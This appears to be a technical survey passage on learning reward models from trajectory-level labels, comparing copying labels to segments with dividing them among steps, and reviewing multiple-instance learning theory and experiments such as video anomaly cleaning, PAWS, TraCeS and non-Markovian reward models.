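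Suppose there are ten useful keychains, each with one working key among twenty, and ten useless ones of the same size. Copying each keychain's label to its keys produces 400 labels. The 200 "useless" labels are all correct, because a useless keychain has no working keys. Of the 200 "useful" labels, only 10 are correct. Overall, 47.5% of the labels are wrong, but every error is a non-working key labelled "useful".

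### Blum and Kalai's reduction

*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) showed that learning with these one-sided errors can be reduced to ordinary learning from noisy labels if every bag contains $r$ instances drawn independently from the same distribution.

The learner takes one instance from each bag, gives it the bag's label and ignores the rest. If the instance is positive, the bag must be positive too, so the label is right. If it is negative, the label is right only when the other $r-1$ instances are also negative. Writing $q$ for the share of all instances that are negative, the probability of a wrong label on a negative instance is

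$$\eta = 1 - q^{\,r-1}$$

The learner now has independent examples in which positives are always labelled correctly and negatives are wrong at a fixed rate. Any algorithm that can handle such noise will solve the original problem. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also known to be efficiently learnable with this noise, although nobody had proved that this must always hold.

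Copying a bag's label to its members can mislabel many of them. If 5% of instances are positive and bags have 20 members, 62% of the negative instances get a positive label. The learner can still tell the two kinds apart, because positive instances always get a positive label. If errors went in both directions, as in Angluin and Laird's theory, an error rate above one half would make the labels support the opposite of the truth.

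The argument assumes that instances are independent, so the rest of the bag doesn't depend on which instance the learner picked, and every negative instance has the same error rate. Taking only one example from each bag also keeps the errors on different examples independent.

Segments of a trajectory violate both conditions. A segment in which a robot hand hovers over a cup is more likely to come from a run that lifts the cup than one in which the hand rests on the table, so hovering segments are wrongly labelled as successes more often than resting ones. Copying also uses many segments from each run and gives them all the same label.

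### Forks, spoons and dependent instances

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, replace the independence assumption with a much weaker one. They let every bag have its own distribution of instances, so one molecule need not share its shapes with another. They then consider the chance that a bag is positive, given that it contains an instance of kind $x$:

$$c(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x)$$

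This is the copied score from the previous section, for labels of 0 and 1. A truly positive instance has $c(x) = 1$, because it never occurs in a negative bag. Doran and Ray assume that every negative instance turns up in negative bags at least some of the time, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$c(x) \le 1-\gamma$$

They illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with a learner that has to recognise spoons from labelled photographs. If every photograph of a spoon also contains a fork, and forks never appear without spoons, the learner can't tell from the labels which object is the spoon. A few labelled photographs of forks alone would let it tell them apart.

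When the assumption holds, copying can rank the instances correctly. If a model's scores are within $\gamma/2$ of $c(x)$ for every instance, all positive instances score above $1-\gamma/2$ and all negative ones score below it. Doran and Ray prove that standard training gets close enough to $c(x)$ for a good ranking, given enough data, even though the error rate differs from one kind of instance to another. Their proof assumes the learner samples one instance per bag, so it doesn't cover the correlated errors that come from using them all. It does allow for positive bags from which the learner drew no positive instance, which is useful when designers sample segments at random and may miss the one that mattered.

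Separating positives from negatives with a cut-off is harder, because the right cut-off depends on $\gamma$, which is unknown. With 62% of negatives mislabelled, every instance is more likely than not to have a positive label, so an ordinary classifier classifies them all as positive. Doran and Ray's guarantee for accurate classification uses a different strategy, which is to choose a classifier that matches every negative label and as many positive labels as possible. This is computationally intractable for some kinds of rule.

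Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, used artificial data to show the difference between ranking instances well and classifying them accurately. They drew points from two overlapping clusters, labelled those on one side of a line positive and the rest negative, then flipped negative labels to positive. They measured ranking by AUC, the probability that a random positive instance scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. With 90% of the negative labels flipped, a standard classifier could reach an AUC of 0.95 given enough data, but its accuracy never exceeded 50.2%. About half the points were positive, so calling every point positive would be about as accurate.

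Copying can cause problems for a reward model even though the model doesn't need a cut-off, because an agent adds up its rewards, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose a segment that completes the task scores 1 and every other segment scores 0.62. If completing the task ends the episode, the agent gets more reward by stalling for two segments (1.24) than by finishing in one. Subtracting 0.62 from every score would remove this incentive, but that requires knowing the error rate, as setting a cut-off does. If all episodes have the same length, the extra 0.62 per segment doesn't change what the agent should do. This argument is an inference from the formula, since neither paper trains agents.

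### How copying does in experiments

The 1997 paper that introduced the field found that ordinary supervised methods did badly on its drug data, and later researchers rarely included copying in their comparisons. *Supervised Versus Multiple Instance Learning* (Ray and Craven, 2005) found that some multiple-instance algorithms consistently beat their ordinary counterparts, but that in several domains an ordinary supervised algorithm beat every multiple-instance algorithm tested. It also found that ordinary learners could improve if they were penalized more heavily for false positives. This makes sense under the classical rule, because copied negative labels are always correct and so every false positive is a real mistake.

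In 2014, Doran and Ray compared copying with four specialised methods on photographs of objects. All five used support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. Copying had poor accuracy, but its AUC was as good as that of the best specialised methods. The photographs suited copying because the photographers had placed every object in front of the same set of backgrounds. Each background therefore appeared in both positive and negative bags, as the theory requires.

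Their 2016 study extended the comparison to 55 datasets, 45 of which had labels for individual instances. The researchers used these labels only for testing. Copying had the best average rank of the five methods at ranking instances. It was slightly behind the best specialised methods at ranking whole bags, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The table below gives average AUCs for copying and two of the specialised methods, calculated from the 45 individual results, because average ranks don't show how far apart the methods were. mi-SVM repeatedly re-estimates which instances in a positive bag are positive, and MI-SVM represents each positive bag by its highest-scoring instance.

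| Data | Datasets | Copying was best of five on | Copying | mi-SVM | MI-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 12 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Newsgroup text | 20 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Birdsong | 13 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| All | 45 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Copying the group's label scored highest more often than any other method, but its average was lower than mi-SVM's because it sometimes did very badly. On seven of the newsgroup datasets it scored between 0.45 and 0.75, while the best specialised method scored above 0.90 on each. On ten others it was the best of the five methods. Doran and Ray don't explain why it did so badly on some datasets.

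The results support their conclusion that copying the group's label should be a standard baseline. They give less support for relying on copying alone, because a designer without instance labels can't easily tell whether it will work poorly on a new dataset.

### Labelling bags is a different task

Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, drop the independence assumption. They allow bags to come from any distribution and the instances in a bag to depend on one another in any way. Their guarantees are for predicting the labels of new bags.

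The central step is a counting argument. Suppose the learner chooses its instance-labelling rule from a class with VC dimension $d$, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit. The labels of the instances determine the labels of the bags, so the class can't label $m$ bags in more ways than it can label the $mr$ instances inside them. A standard result limits that number to $(emr/d)^d$, where $e$ is about 2.718. To fit every possible labelling of the $m$ bags, the class would need $2^m$ ways, and so

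$$m \le d \log_2\!\left(\frac{e\,m\,r}{d}\right)$$

The bag size $r$ appears only inside the logarithm. For $d = 10$, the largest $m$ that satisfies the inequality is 89 with 20 instances per bag and 153 with 1,000. According to this bound, making bags fifty times as large less than doubles the amount of data needed. Sabato and Tishby also give an algorithm that builds a bag classifier from any ordinary learner that can handle one-sided errors. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with bag size.

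None of this guarantees correct labels for the instances. Sabato and Tishby point out that if every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, all the bags are positive, so the bag labels can't distinguish the two kinds of instance. A classifier could mislabel every instance and still label every bag correctly.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose each unsafe run of a robot contains five collisions, and a classifier detects only the loudest one. It labels every run correctly but misses 80% of the collisions. If an alarm sounds after every collision and at no other time, a classifier that detects only the alarm will label every run correctly without recognising any collisions. A reward model can likewise rank trajectories correctly while scoring their segments wrongly, as in the earlier G, M and C example.

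A good instance classifier, by contrast, gives some assurance of accuracy on bags. Doran and Ray prove that if bags have at most $r$ members, the error rate on bags is at most $r$ times the error rate on instances. This allows a lot of error on long runs. A 1% error rate on segments could mean up to 50% on runs of 50 segments, because one false alarm is enough to mislabel a safe run.

### When every member counts

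The classical rule fits a keychain, but it doesn't fit a game in which every minute adds to the score. Foulds and Frank describe an alternative, the *collective assumption*, under which all the instances in a bag contribute equally to its label. In reward learning, the natural version is

$$Y = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is now the reward of segment $i$. For runs of equal length, this puts them in the same order as their returns.

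Foulds and Frank also describe rules between these two. Under a *presence-based* rule, a bag is positive only if it contains every required kind of instance. For example, a photograph shows a beach if it contains both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert. *Threshold-based* rules require a minimum number of each kind, and *count-based* rules add a maximum.

The right rule depends on what people were judging:

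| Judgment of the run | Rule that fits | Copied labels that are always right |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hit someone | Classical, with a collision as the positive instance | "Safe", on every segment of a run without a collision |
| The robot reached the goal | Classical, if a positive segment is one that shows the goal being reached | "Failure", in the sense that the segment doesn't show the goal being reached |
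| The robot washed, dried and put away the plate | Presence-based | None |
| This game was better than that one | Collective | None |

Safety violations are the clearest case for the classical rule, provided "unsafe" is the positive label. Foulds and Frank stress that the rule is asymmetric. A run is unsafe if any segment is unsafe, and safe only if all of them are. Designers who made "safe" the positive label would wrongly trust the "unsafe" labels copied to segments of unsafe runs, even though some of those segments may be safe.

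Success labels fit the classical rule only if each segment is judged on whether it shows a success. A robot that approaches a cup perfectly and then drops it has failed, and none of its segments shows a success. The "failure" label on the approach is correct if it means that the cup has not been lifted, but wrong if it means that the robot was doing badly. A reward model meant to guide the robot towards the cup has to measure whether the robot is doing well.

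Copying can still help when the classical rule doesn't hold. Foulds and Frank describe Two-Level Classification, which copies each bag's label to its instances and trains a decision tree on them. It then counts how many of each bag's instances reach each branch of the tree, and a second model predicts the bag's label from those counts. Wrong instance labels do less harm because the tree only has to find useful categories of instance, and the second model learns how those categories relate to the bag's label.

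The choice of rule may also matter less in practice than in theory. Foulds and Frank report that several methods that ignore the classical rule did very well on the original drug data, even though the rule's inventors had considered it essential for that data.

### Cleaning copied labels in surveillance video

In *Graph Convolutional Label Noise Cleaner*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2019) try to find unusual events, such as crimes, in surveillance video. They copy each training video's single label, normal or anomalous, to all of its short snippets, then try to correct the wrong labels. Under the classical rule, every snippet of a normal video is labelled correctly, but an anomalous video may consist mostly of normal snippets, which get the wrong label.

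They first train an action classifier, a network that recognises actions in video, on the copied labels. They then have it score ten differently cropped versions of each snippet. If the ten scores nearly agree, they treat the snippet's score as reliable. A second network passes the reliable scores on to the other snippets of the same video, relying on two kinds of link. Snippets that look alike to the classifier have a strong link, and so do snippets that are close in time. The time link between snippets $i$ and $j$ has strength

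$$e^{-|i-j|}$$

which is 0.37 for neighbours and less than 0.01 for snippets five places apart. Zhong and colleagues retrain the classifier on the cleaned labels and then repeat the process, so the final classifier has gone through two rounds of cleaning.

The table gives the AUC on single frames of test videos, in per cent. Optical flow represents movement between frames, and C3D is a network that processes several frames together.

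| Dataset | Classifier input or type | Copied labels | After two rounds of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | Optical flow | 70.9 | 78.1 |
| ShanghaiTech | Optical flow | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| ShanghaiTech | Colour images | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| ShanghaiTech | C3D | 73.8 | 76.4 |

Cleaning helped in all four cases, by 2.7 to 7.2 points. UCF-Crime is the larger dataset, with 1,610 training videos and 290 test videos. The best earlier multiple-instance method scored 75.4 there, and the optical-flow classifier scored below that before cleaning and above it afterwards. Zhong and colleagues also trained the whole video network, while the earlier methods used features extracted in advance, so this doesn't prove that cleaning beats multiple-instance learning in general.

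They tested the two kinds of link separately on UCF-Crime, with one round of cleaning and a simplified training loss. Uncleaned labels gave an optical-flow score of 70.9. Time links alone raised it to 72.9, similarity links alone to 72.4, and both together to 73.8. When they gave all the links the same strength, the score fell to between 67 and 68, which shows that the benefit came from the information in the links.

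Similarity can also spread a label too far. In one video, a student jumps over a rail, and the similarity links marked the run-up and the slowing down afterwards as anomalous too, possibly because all three involve fast movement in the same direction. Combining both kinds of link gave more precise labels.

Zhong and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2016 method by Hou and colleagues for classifying microscope images of tissue. That method cuts a slide into patches, copies the slide's label to them and excludes patches whose predicted label doesn't match the slide's. It would exclude a snippet from an anomalous video that scores 0.2 in all ten crops. Zhong and colleagues keep the snippet, because ten consistent low scores make it a reliable example of a normal snippet.

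Both approaches depend on the classifier's own predictions, so neither is likely to remove a confounded feature. If guards always arrive after a crime and never appear in normal videos, the classifier will give snippets of guards high anomaly scores. Cleaning would then spread that mistake to similar snippets. Zhong and colleagues don't test such a case, but it has the same structure as the example of the fork that never appears without a spoon.

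### From positive bags to better trajectories

When a ranking of two trajectories is copied to their segments, both the "better" and the "worse" labels can be wrong. Rankings therefore have no equivalent of the useless keychain, where every key is certain to be useless. This undermines several of the results above when they are applied to rankings. Penalising false positives more heavily is no longer justified, and a cleaning method has no set of labels known to be correct to start from.

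The guarantee about ranking instances also fails. Under the classical rule, copying with unlimited data can at worst tie a worthless instance with a positive one, because positive instances already have the highest possible score. With rankings, the worthless instance can score higher. Suppose 80% of a good manoeuvre's appearances are in the better half of games, because weak players sometimes manage it too, while a worthless habit of strong players has 90% of its appearances there. The copied scores are 0.8 and 0.9, so the habit ranks higher. Doran and Ray's condition holds for the habit, since 10% of its appearances are in bad games, but ranking the manoeuvre higher would require that share to exceed the manoeuvre's 20%.

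Sabato and Tishby's bound applies better here because it holds for any known rule that turns instance labels into a bag label. Suppose each step is either good or bad, and people prefer the run with more good steps. Each pair of runs can then be treated as one bag, labelled by which run was better. The data needed to predict such preferences grows only with the logarithm of the runs' length, even though the steps depend on one another. Applying the bound to pairs is an inference, and it assumes that the pairs are independent, which the 66 pairs from twelve ranked games are not. The bound also guarantees only that the learner will order new runs well, not that it will score their steps correctly.

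Designers who want to copy labels can sometimes restore the one-sided rule by changing the question. A label for which of two runs was better can be wrong for any segment, but if the question is whether the robot hit anyone, a "no" for the run is correct for every segment in it.

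## Can a model divide a trajectory's label among its steps instead?

Designers who can't switch to a question with a one-sided answer can still avoid labelling segments falsely by using a bag-level loss. The reward model scores every step, and the loss compares the trajectory's label only with the sum of those scores.

Dividing the label this way removes the bias that comes from copying it. But it usually needs more trajectories, and if those trajectories are too similar, many wrong divisions fit the labels as well as the right one.

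### Fitting only the total

If the label is a return $R(\tau)$, the loss is

$$\sum_{\tau}\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s)\Big)^2$$

If the label is a ranking, the Bradley–Terry loss on full trajectories does the same job.

In the earlier example, copying ranked the worthless segment M above G, the only segment that earns anything. If G, M and C now stand for the three unknown rewards, the three recordings give three equations:

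$$2G + 4M + 4C = 2, \qquad G + 9C = 1, \qquad 10C = 0$$

The last equation gives $C = 0$, and the middle one then gives $G = 1$. In the first equation, the two $G$s account for the whole return of 2, so $M = 0$.

Now suppose nobody had recorded the worst run. Two equations remain for three unknowns, and any number $c$ gives a perfect fit:

$$C = c, \qquad G = 1 - 9c, \qquad M = 3.5c$$

The true rewards have $c = 0$. With $c = 0.1$, M is worth 0.35 and the other two are worth 0.1 each, so M ranks first again. Training has to reach one of the solutions in this family. For a linear model that starts from zero, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards, which is $G = 0.14$, $M = 0.33$ and $C = 0.10$. This solution has zero loss but still gives the wrong ranking.

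Extra recordings help only if the segments occur in different ratios. If every player performs M exactly twice for each G, and C is worth nothing, the labels determine only that $G + 2M = 1$. The values $G = 0$ and $M = 0.5$ would then fit a million recordings as well as the true values do. The fork that always appears with a spoon poses the same problem.

Rankings constrain a model even less than returns do. To order the three original recordings correctly, a model needs only $G > C$ and $G + 4M > 5C$. Both hold when $G = 1$, $M = 10$ and $C = 0$.

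### Using the totals and ignoring the steps

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) learns an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in the same state. It fits the advantage to comparisons of 64-step segments, so the data constrain only its sum over a segment. This leaves the single-step values ambiguous, so PAWS trains the agent on the sums instead of the single-step values that most methods use.

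The agent learns by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those from good segments. Every action in a segment $\sigma$ gets the same weight,

$$w(\sigma) = \exp\big(A(\sigma)/\lambda\big)$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the segment's summed advantage and a smaller $\lambda$ favours the best segments more strongly. This is a form of copying at a later stage, because each action inherits its segment's predicted score.

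The table shows average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with ranges covering two network designs. Preference Transformer had the highest average among the rival methods.

| Comparisons | PAWS | Same advantage models, used step by step | Preference Transformer | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51–52% | 40–44% | 50% | 46% |
| 500 | 78% | 63–67% | 74% | 57% |

With 50 comparisons, the step-by-step version did worse than imitation that ignored the preferences. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage model once on 64-step segments, then shortened the segments used to train the agent. Success fell as the segments got shorter, from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8.

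They also collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people. On a door-opening task, the two PAWS versions succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, against 77% for the best competing method. On a button-pressing task, the differences were within the margin of error.

These results depend on where the recordings came from. Each dataset mixed recordings from four checkpoints of one agent, from poor to good, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when quality varies within a segment. PAWS therefore works under much the same condition as copying does. Each score is also the method's peak during training, so it is a best case.

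### Models with a memory

Adding up separate step scores assumes that a step's value doesn't depend on what came before. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. It treats each trajectory as a bag whose label is its return, and gives the reward model a memory.

Their five tasks all require one. In four of them, an agent moves around a square, and the model's only input is the agent's position. In Timer, each step in a treasure zone loses a point at first and earns a point after step 50. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Key, the zone gives points only if the agent has already picked up a key. In Charger, it gives more points the longer the agent has charged up elsewhere. In the fifth task, Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps,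 then take off and hover.

Early and colleagues compared four models. Three of them use an LSTM, a network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. The table gives mean squared errors on the Key task, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Where the step rewards come from | Error on returns | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN | Scores each step alone, then adds | 7.76 | 0.011 |
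| Embedding Space LSTM | Predicts the return so far; a step's reward is the change in that prediction | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Instance Space LSTM | Scores each step from the memory, then adds | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | As above, with the current step as a direct extra input | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The Embedding Space LSTM predicted returns best, but its step rewards were almost as bad as those of the model with no memory. A designer who could check only the returns would have picked it. The CSC model had the best average performance across the tasks, and agents trained with it came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and hidden information. On Timer and Lunar Lander, the agents trained with CSC did better than the agents given this information.

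The true rewards in Lunar Lander are never negative, but many of the models divided the label wrongly, giving some steps negative rewards and inflating others to compensate. Changing the output layer to discourage negative values helped immediately, though some training runs still got stuck. Early and colleagues report only the better half of the ten runs, which they chose by comparing the predictions with the true step rewards. Someone working from human labels couldn't choose runs this way, because they wouldn't have the true step rewards.

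Among other remedies, they propose penalizing variance in the predicted step rewards. Copying the trajectory's label to its segments adds the same kind of penalty, as Javanmard and colleagues' identity shows for squared loss. A small amount of copying might therefore help to choose among the divisions that fit the trajectory labels, though it would add some bias.

Early and colleagues tested robustness by swapping up to half of the return labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the CSC model did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels. This is a weak comparison, because the memoryless model can't represent these tasks. The labels were numerical returns from a simulated scorer, with about 5,000 trajectories for each of the four navigation tasks. The method has not been tested on human labels or with only a few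 dozen trajectories.

Copying a trajectory's label to short segments would be a particular problem in the Key task. A segment inside the treasure zone looks the same whether or not the agent has the key, because the segment leaves out the earlier steps that show whether the agent got it.

### Dividing a safety judgment

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) divides a yes-or-no label among a run's steps. Its simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe steps, and a run is acceptable if its total cost is at most 25. The learner knows neither the costs nor the limit. No single step makes a run unacceptable, so the classical rule of multiple-instance learning doesn't apply.

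The TraCeS model gives each step $t$ a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to predict the probability that the run is still acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad c_t = -\log p_t$$

If one step has a factor of 0.1 and all the others have a factor of 1, the run has a 10% chance of being acceptable. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of the per-step values $c_t$, so this is another sum-and-fit model. The agent maximizes its ordinary reward while keeping the average total of $c_t$ below $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. If the predictions are right, at least 90% of its runs will then be acceptable.

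The trained agents' average cost was below 25 on all twelve tasks. A simpler baseline, which adds up costs from a memoryless network and estimates the limit, stayed below 25 on only five. Low and colleagues suggest that the baseline does worse because it has many solutions, since raising the estimated limit and the total cost by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

But in the main experiments, each run had more than one label. The learner was told every 5 or 20 steps whether the run was still acceptable, so a 1,000-step run labelled every 20 steps had 50 labels. With 5,000 labelled runs and a single label at the end of each, the average cost stayed within the limit on two of four tasks (16.6 and 6.2) and exceeded it on the other two (26.6 and 50.8).

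In a small human study, an annotator labelled 100 runs of a simulated robot per training seed, marking only whether the robot fell over within 150 steps. The TraCeS agents stayed up in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 and 10 for the two other methods.

Low and colleagues also flipped the labels at random, with 1,000 labelled runs per experiment. Each cell shows the average cost, then the reward.

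| Task | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3, 2,522 | 15.9, 2,607 | 24.4, 2,293 | 17.2, 2,346 |
| Hopper | 18.0, 1,426 | 33.9, 1,344 | 27.3, 1,373 | 49.0, 1,310 |
| AntRun | 23.0, 494 | 21.0, 469 | 18.8, 364 | 25.8, 310 |
| CarRun | 21.4, 566 | 17.8, 544 | 11.7, 532 | 27.4, 457 |

Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the four tasks, but Hopper exceeded the limit with only 5% of labels flipped. With 20% flipped, three of the four tasks exceeded it, and results varied widely between training runs.

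The test is also milder than it looks, because each flip changes only one of the many labels on a run, and the correct labels around it can offset the error. When a person misjudges a whole run, the run's only label is wrong, so there are no correct labels to offset it.

### How much data does dividing need?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that fitting only the totals can work nearly as well as having the true reward of every step. They measure success by whether the learned reward correctly predicts a new agent's average return.

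Their guarantee depends on how well the recordings cover what the new agent does. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that agent $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $\pi_{\text{off}}$ be whoever made the recordings. The coverage ratio is

$$C_{sa} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}$$

with each step of the run treated separately. A cruder measure, $C_{traj}$, compares the probabilities of complete trajectories. The two can differ enormously. Suppose each of a run's ten segments is M with probability one tenth, independently of the rest, and the state records only the position in the run. An agent that always plays M does so ten times as often as the recordings at every position, so $C_{sa} = 10$. But a run made up entirely of Ms turns up once in ten billion recordings, so $C_{traj} = 10^{10}$.

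Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough. With $n$ recordings of $H$ steps, returns between 0 and 1, and a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward models that includes the true one, the error in the new agent's predicted average return is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Under this bound, doubling the length of the runs therefore multiplies the data required by at most eight if coverage stays the same.

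The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. A learned reward might be too high by 1 at one step and too low by 1 at a later one, so its totals match every recording. A new agent might then collect the first error and avoid the second. Write $f$ for the learned reward minus the true one, and $f(\tau)$ for its sum over a trajectory. The *change of trajectory measure lemma* limits the damage:

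$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[|f(\tau)|\big] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H^3\, C_{sa}\; \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

The argument starts from a state that the recordings reach often. Given that state, what happens afterwards is independent of what happened before. If the error accumulated before the state varied from run to run, the later error couldn't cancel that variation, so the total error would vary too. If the total error is small, the accumulated error at each common state must therefore be nearly constant. The recordings rarely reach states where this fails, and the new agent reaches them at most $C_{sa}$ times as often. Applying this step by step through the run shows that the new agent's total error is also small.

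This guarantee covers average returns, and the individual step rewards can still be wrong. Suppose every recorded player who picks up a key also opens the door, which earns a point. A model that gives the point to the key fits the totals perfectly. It would wrongly reward an agent that picks up the key and walks away, but no recorded player does this, so $C_{sa}$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. If a tenth of the players had walked away, the model would have had to give the point to the door to fit the totals.

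Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons of full trajectories, where the error bound grows by a factor of $V e^{2V}$ and $V$ is the largest possible return. The exponential part is about 7 for $V = 1$ and 22,000 for $V = 5$. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model itself. When one trajectory is far better than the other, the outcome of the comparison is almost certain and gives little information about the size of the gap.

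Designers who can restart the task from the middle of a run and see how it ends can reward each step with its advantage under a reference policy. This is safe for any reference policy, because an agent that maximizes the sum of the advantages also maximizes the true return. Rewarding each action with its expected future return instead can produce a worse agent, because a reward near the end then counts again at every earlier step.

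The coverage condition is much harder to meet when the state contains the full history. Two runs that differ at the first step then never share a state again, and $C_{sa}$ becomes as large as $C_{traj}$. Jia and colleagues note that this happens in language models whose state is all the preceding text. It could also happen in a reward model with a large memory, which is a reason to prefer a small memory, such as the two numbers that Early and colleagues allowed.

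### Do newer results contradict this?

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that judging early steps from final outcomes can take exponentially many labels. The idea is that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. Let $\eta < 1$ be the largest fraction of the statistical difference that survives a step, and $\Delta^2$ the size of the difference just after step $t$. Telling a good step $t$ from a bad one with total error $\epsilon$ then requires at least

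$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, as long as $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1. For example, if a run is always in a good or a bad state and switches with probability 5% at each step, $\eta$ is 0.81. A step 20 places from the end then needs about 68 times as many labels as the last step, and a step 50 places from the end about 38,000 times as many.

Rearranging the formula gives the *critical horizon*, roughly $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$, which is how many steps back $n$ outcomes remain informative. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is 44 steps for a thousand outcomes and 109 for a million.

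Both theorems can be true because they concern different problems:

| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be learned | The average return of a new agent | Whether one particular step was good |
| Evidence used | States, actions and totals | Final outcomes only |
| Main condition | The recordings cover the new agent's steps | Later steps blur earlier differences |
| Labels needed | Grow as a power of the run's length | Grow exponentially with distance from the end |

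The most important difference is in the evidence. In the two-state example, a few dozen labelled runs would show that runs succeed when they end in the good state. Even without labels, the recordings show how often each state follows the other. Together, these facts show whether an early good state helps, without requiring exponentially many outcomes. Emadi's bound rules out only tests that ignore the states between the early state and the outcome.

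Emadi argues that the theorem by Jia and colleagues doesn't cover this setting, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the horizon. This is right when the state is the full history, but it doesn't follow for the simplified states that the proof uses. If every state can follow every other with probability at least $p$, each state appears at every later step with at least that probability, so the ratio stays bounded as long as the recordings also include every action often enough. This is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

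Misjudging a step whose influence on the outcome has faded also does little harm, at least for agents that behave like the recorded ones. The error could matter more for a better agent, which might exploit an early advantage that the recorded players wasted. It also matters in tasks such as proofs, where every step must be valid even if the outcome is correct.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives a separation of order $n/\log n$ for supervising chains of reasoning and links the gap to a condition called chain non-redundancy. The appendix writes the same result as $T/\log T$, so the variable is probably the number of steps, in which case the gap grows more slowly than that number. Jia and colleagues claim equivalence only up to powers of the horizon, so their result is consistent with a gap of that size.

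Emadi's result does support labelling a run at intermediate points, as Low and colleagues did. With a checkpoint every $k$ steps, the worst case requires about $(1/\eta)^k$ labels instead of $(1/\eta)^H$. For that number to grow only as a power of $H$, checkpoints can be at most about $\log H$ steps apart, so long runs need many of them.

### When copying still wins

Twelve ranked games are far from the conditions in which dividing labels has worked. Early and colleagues had thousands of labelled trajectories, as did Low and colleagues in their main experiments. In the linear model that Javanmard and colleagues analyzed, fitting the totals alone gives a stable estimate only if there are more trajectories than features, so twelve trajectories would allow at most eleven features unless a penalty constrains the fit.

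Noisy labels also favour copying, as their bias–variance result shows, and the G, M and C example makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose the three reported returns have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gap between neighbouring returns. The two methods then get the order of the segments right this often:

| Correct order | Copying | Dividing |
|---|---|---|
| G above C | 92% | 76% |
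| G above M | 24% | 69% |

Copying separates G from C more reliably, because it averages the reported returns, whereas dividing subtracts one noisy return from another. But copying ranks the confounded habit M above G about three times out of four. So copying is better for noisy labels only when the designer has reason to think that confounded features are weak.

Long trajectories are a more practical obstacle. To fit a trajectory's total, the program has to score every step before it can update the model, which takes a lot of memory when each step is an image. If it instead copies the trajectory's label to short segments, it can process one segment at a time.

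There is a compromise for labels that are returns. The program can draw $m$ of a trajectory's $T$ steps at random, with repeats allowed, and multiply their summed scores by $T/m$ to estimate the total. Averaged over the random draws, the squared error is

$$\big(R(\tau) - G(\tau)\big)^2 + \frac{T^2}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the predicted return and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within the trajectory. With $m = 1$ this is exactly copying, up to a constant factor. As $m$ grows, the penalty for telling steps apart shrinks and the loss approaches pure dividing. A designer could therefore start with a small $m$ while labelled trajectories are scarce and raise it as more come in.

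## What is gained by asking people about the segments themselves?

Asking people about the segments can add information that copying and dividing cannot, because those two methods only reuse judgments that people have already given. If a losing game contains an excellent manoeuvre, a person who watches that clip can say so, whereas copying marks it as the worse segment almost every time.

Asking people to label the segments themselves helps most when they can only choose between two options, because a binary answer about a long trajectory often contains very little information. It helps much less when they can give numerical scores. Asking also takes people's time, and they don't seem to judge a segment only by the reward earned during it, even though the usual loss is based on that assumption.

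### Comparing short clips

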